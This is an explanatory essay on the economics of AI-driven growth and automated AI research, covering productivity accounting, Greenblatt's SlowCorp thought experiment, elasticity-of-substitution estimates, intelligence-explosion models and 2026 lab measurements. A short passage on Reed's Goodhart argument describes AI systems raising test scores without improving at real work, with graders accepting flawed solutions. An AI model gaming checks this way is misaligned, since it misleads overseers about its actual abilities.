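Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object to the picture as an economic forecast in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate that public and private research and development added about 0.4 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, only about a fifth of the total of about 1.9% a year. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

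Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They also think much of this ordinary work will be easier to automate than research. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve skills such as handling samples, operating instruments and directing studies.

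If research contributed ten times as much to labour productivity growth and nothing else changed, its contribution would rise from 0.4 percentage points to 4, and productivity would grow by about 5.5% a year. That would be extraordinary, and Epoch AI accepts that fully automated research would probably add at least a few points to growth. But 5.5% is well below the 10% to 20% annual economic growth that Amodei has suggested may be possible.

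One reply is that the accounting understates research's contribution to growth. Companies buy more equipment partly because new technology makes it worth buying, and in standard growth models this investment stops raising output per worker if technology stops improving. Research accounts for about half of the growth that doesn't come from added capital or a better-trained workforce. Erdil and Barnett consider the related argument that research has large benefits missing from the data. They answer that even a well-known study that credits research with all growth not due to capital or training implies that a 1% increase in research spending raises output by only about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

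Amodei's forecast also doesn't depend on research producing all the growth. His geniuses can do any job that people do on a computer, and he expects gains in manufacturing, supply chains and finance. Erdil and Barnett's objection therefore does little to weaken his biology forecast, apart from their point about hands-on work, but it is a reason not to treat a century of science as a century of economic growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its measured capabilities.

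### Where extra genius is worth having

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models an economy with two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty. Geniuses create new knowledge, at a cost that rises with its distance from what people already know. When geniuses are scarce, they work mainly on questions at the edge of a field instead of those halfway between known answers.

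Suppose doctors know how patients respond to 10 and 20 milligrams of a drug. A routine worker can make a reasonable guess about 15 milligrams. A genius is more useful for predicting the response to 60 milligrams, because doctors have no results for doses above 20.

In the model, once AI geniuses are available, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI may displace routine workers completely if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. The value of extra genius therefore depends on where it is used, and the millionth copy may improve answers that were already good enough.

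Companies also have to find uses for genius-level AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Agrawal and Gans warning that a persuasive AI proposal can fail in practice because of poor data, governance or human factors. Organisations would need pilots, audits and controlled comparisons to learn what works. He writes that the supply of genius-level AI may exceed demand in the short run.

Amodei's best answer is that biology has plenty of valuable unsolved problems. He also argues that medicine is unusually good at using its discoveries, since doctors and patients generally adopt new drugs once they are available. The answer is weaker for ordinary companies, where a new idea may require changing the whole organisation. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human geniuses keep an advantage over AI, at least for a time, on problems far from existing knowledge. Amodei rules this out in most fields by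 defining his AI as better than the best people.

### Can geniuses learn inside a datacenter?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems cut off from the world could not become good at most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated system could keep raising its test scores without getting better at real work.

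Reed begins by arguing that a model can learn programming from examples of the work itself, because programmers have left behind vast amounts of code. For most other jobs, the available text only describes or comments on the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from each example wouldn't help if the relevant examples didn't exist.

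Reed anticipates the reply that AI could practise in simulations and, like Kelly, objects that someone has to check a simulation against reality, which an isolated system can't do. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. He adds that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can know for certain which product customers will prefer until they can buy it.

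A more promising reply is that the geniuses could arrive with little experience and learn quickly on the job, as talented people do. Reed doubts that an isolated system could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But developers could test it on unfamiliar games, programming languages or mathematical subjects. Success would be good evidence that the method works in similar fields, though weaker evidence that it works for negotiation or running a company.

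However, Amodei's geniuses can use the internet, talk to people and direct experiments, and his forecast for biology depends on their doing so. Reed also expects superintelligence to come eventually, through use across the economy, so his argument mainly affects when the country of geniuses could exist. Amodei counts his five to ten years from the point when AI is already better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. If reaching that level takes years of practice in laboratories and companies, the compressed century starts later, though it could still be just as short.

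## How much would fast automated researchers speed up AI research?

One careful guess is that 200,000 automated researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person, would make AI algorithms improve about 20 times as fast. The gain could be much smaller, because experiments need computing power and nobody knows how far extra thinking can replace it. By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work at leading AI companies, but it is unclear from the companies' figures how much this had sped up their progress.

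### Three imaginary companies

The guess comes from Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The post compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a chip that many AI companies use.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
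|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Like the median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company once AI does all its research. Its researchers get 50 years because they do 50 years of work in one calendar year, and it has fewer chips so that total compute stays the same. SlowCorp is a version of NormalCorp with much less time, fewer people and no outstanding researchers.

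Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, or larger, so he expects it to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times.

Greenblatt asks why extra labour should stop being useful at the level humans happen to supply, as some people imply when they say that SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would be only a little faster than NormalCorp. He imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than us and whose best researchers are like our median ones. They could run the same thought experiment with a company like NormalCorp as the imaginary fast one. If they decided that faster researchers would hardly help, we would think they were wrong.

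If algorithms improved 20 times as fast, AI as a whole would speed up by less than that, because its progress also depends on companies buying more and better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective computing power by 3 each year, and that hardware and spending together multiply it by 3.75. If algorithms made 20 years of progress in one year while hardware and spending grew at their usual pace, effective computing power would grow as much in that year as it now does in about 9.6 years.

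AutomatedCorp is also a generous picture of automated research. Greenblatt assumes that its copies have overcome their tendency to think alike. His factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination, so the copies themselves think at most about 17 times as fast as people, which is still faster than today's agents.

### Is adding labour the reverse of taking it away?

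Extra workers probably add less when a company is already large, so Greenblatt made AutomatedCorp's workforce 50 times the size of NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only five times smaller. The two changes matter about equally if the parallel exponent, λ, is 0.7 for the small companies and 0.3 for the large ones, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both close to 3. He conceded that losing a company's few best researchers might hurt more than gaining thousands like them would help.

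One commenter on *Slow corporations* objected that SlowCorp would do badly because AI companies have built their methods around today's mix of people and chips, a reason unrelated to the value of labour. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and only a week to work, which is too short for a normal large training run. If AI had always developed under these conditions, companies would have learned to finish training runs in a day and would have automated much of the tuning that people now do. The commenter thought that a SlowCorp adapted in this way would still be slower than today's companies, but couldn't say by how much.

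Greenblatt had anticipated a similar worry, that AI research might respond to computing power as a farm responds to water. A hundredth of the usual water would greatly shrink the wheat harvest, but a hundred times as much wouldn't increase it by much. He doubted the comparison because the computing power behind AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition program, and had remained useful. The reader answered that the field had adapted to this growth gradually. But AutomatedCorp would have plenty of thinking time to adapt too, so the objection makes Greenblatt's figure less certain but doesn't show that it is too high.

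Another reader pointed out that ten times as many chips don't make a training run ten times faster, because the chips have to exchange data. Greenblatt replied that we should ignore this handicap, for example by imagining that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast. The reader accepted the reply but still couldn't ignore the handicap. So SlowCorp may seem hopeless partly because of a problem the argument is meant to exclude.

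Real automated researchers would have the opposite problem. To someone who works 50 times as fast as a person, a three-month training run would seem to last more than 12 years. AutomatedCorp could run smaller experiments in the meantime, and Greenblatt suggests that training a model about as able as GPT-4 might take 15,000 chip-hours. The copies would use about a fifth of the company's 10 million chips. The remaining 8 million could do about 4.7 million such training runs in a year, while the researchers did 10 million years of thinking. On average, each researcher would get one run for about every two years of thinking.

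A more serious objection is that progress may depend on experiments at close to full size. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so companies test them at nearly full scale. Companies' computing power has grown enormously, but so have their models, and the number of these large experiments they can run may not have grown much. If both are true, the history since AlexNet doesn't show how well AI research progresses when the balance between researchers and experiments changes.

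Greenblatt answered, with low confidence, that small experiments probably remain informative. A company could also aim for a smaller model, trained with a thousandth of the computing power it could otherwise use. It would give up only a little over four years of progress in algorithms, and could run many experiments near that size. His critic asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, would have led to models that reason or use tools, since such small models might have been too weak to show that the methods worked.

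### Can thinking replace computing power?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research effort F depends on computing power for experiments, C, and on labour, L, with weights γ and 1 − γ:

F = (γC^a + (1 − γ)L^a)^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is near 0, adding researchers is useless without adding computing power, and vice versa. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases but computing power stays fixed, assuming both inputs have equal weight and start at the same level.

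| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.893 | 2.9 times | 16 times | 325 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |

We can use the same formula to check Greenblatt's symmetry argument. If we measure labour as time multiplied by people, SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's. If σ is 1 and SlowCorp makes a tenth of NormalCorp's progress, AutomatedCorp makes about 26 times NormalCorp's progress. This is close to Greenblatt's guess, even though the calculation ignores the quality of the researchers.

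But if σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, SlowCorp does 125 times worse than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp does only twice as well. So one can consistently believe that losing labour would be a disaster and that adding it would hardly help. Greenblatt is right that we shouldn't assume we are at the point where adding labour stops helping, but we can't assume we are far from it either, so we need evidence about σ.

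### Two estimates that conflict

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. The more easily companies can replace researchers with computing power, the more of it they should have bought per employee as its price fell. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that each input can easily replace the other.

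They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. In their theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

The estimates conflict because they depend on whether companies are treated as buying computing power or large experiments. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest models come to need 1,000 times as much of it. One large experiment then costs 100 times as much as before. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on computing, they could be replacing labour with cheaper computing power, or they could equally be paying more for experiments they can't do without.

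The data aren't enough to tell which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

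The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that computing power would eventually limit progress. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by about 16 when σ is 0.89, compared with 330 when it is 2.58.

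Automated researchers could also change the relationship between research labour and compute by becoming much better at predicting a large model's behaviour from small experiments. The same chips would then provide many more useful experiments, even if σ were close to zero. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant.

### When better AI supplies more researchers

So far, we have assumed a fixed number of automated researchers. But better algorithms would let a company run more copies on the same chips, and those copies could improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu worked out when this feedback leads to runaway growth without more hardware. As in the earlier discussion of economic growth, β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

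- If σ is above 1, growth runs away when λ is greater than β, because the extra copies do more than make up for the growing difficulty.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ(1 − γ) has to be greater than β, since labour does only part of the work.
- If σ is below 1, growth runs away only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

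Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models progress from the point when AI can fully automate AI research, with hardware held fixed. The result depends mainly on how much automation speeds up progress at first, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how far algorithms can improve before they reach a limit. The model assumes λ is below 1.

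They gave about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. These probabilities rest largely on judgement, since nobody has observed fully automated AI research.

To see what λ does in a model of this kind, let r = λ/β and suppose that the number of copies rises in proportion to A, the efficiency of the algorithms. If labour is the only input that matters, the growth rate of A is proportional to

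A^(λ(1 − 1/r)).

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, and λ controls how quickly this happens. With r = 1.2, each tenfold improvement in algorithms raises the growth rate by 17% if λ is 0.4 and by 36% if λ is 0.8. A low λ also reduces the initial jump in the pace of progress when a company switches from thousands of people to a much larger number of AI copies.

A shortage of anything else that research needs could weaken the feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists computing power, which is needed to run experiments, run the automated researchers and train new models. It also lists human labour, as long as AI can do only some of the tasks. Some forecasts don't include all of these limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI takes over tasks from human researchers but leaves out the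 computing power needed for experiments and training.

The speedup may also depend on the type of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. These results may not hold for large models. Automated researchers could work on data too, but they can't improve it by thinking alone, because they also have to collect or generate it and train models on it.

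### What AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic made its own estimate by compiling about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal work records and messages and sorting them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

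By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

The 26% is a share of work, not a speedup. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true speedup could be higher, because people probably work faster when they collaborate with AI. It could be lower if the tasks that Claude leads rarely hold up a project. Claude's ratings of its own role could also be wrong.

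*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of model abilities had risen steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

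In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. This could be consistent with the October finding, because if progress is getting harder, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. He may also have had newer results in mind. Neither his statement nor the October finding shows how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

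### Why more code is not more progress

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before they used AI. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had therefore made each researcher more than twice as productive. In another note, METR (2026) cautions that it is hard to infer research productivity from the amount of code. It also cites researchers' own estimates of how much AI had helped them, about fourfold in one report and twofold in another. Both reports included a warning to treat these figures with great caution.

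The numbers can differ so much if research output grows more slowly than the amount of code. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code only doubles research output. The relationship could be weaker still, because code can be much longer than it needs to be, as it was in Cursor's first swarm.

A shortage of chips may delay experiments even when the code is good, which could be why the number of experiments at OpenAI grew far less than its researchers' token use. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress.

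### A sudden improvement in prediction

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) presents OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

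In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as about five years at the old one.

The change may have little to do with automated research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could have used the computing power it had built up in the meantime to train larger models. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

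Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would account for less than half of a nine-month fall at the new rate. But if pretraining had stalled, the old rate was low, so it isn't a fair guide to how much progress OpenAI had stored up.

The measurement has problems too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but expresses doubt about this. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test sample was small. It changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for this.

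Loss also misses a large part of AI progress. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

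Two broader capability indexes show no acceleration to match the break in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The indexes may also miss some improvement, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

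Progress on the indexes has sped up before. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on one index in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credited coding agents for the later speedup, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the earlier one. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later than OpenAI, could explain both.

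A company could measure how much automated researchers contribute by giving similar research projects the same computing power but different amounts of AI help, then comparing how long they take to reach the same result. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised experiments to measure how far labour and computing power can replace each other. Pachocki expects that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, and such experiments could show how much of it came from the AI.
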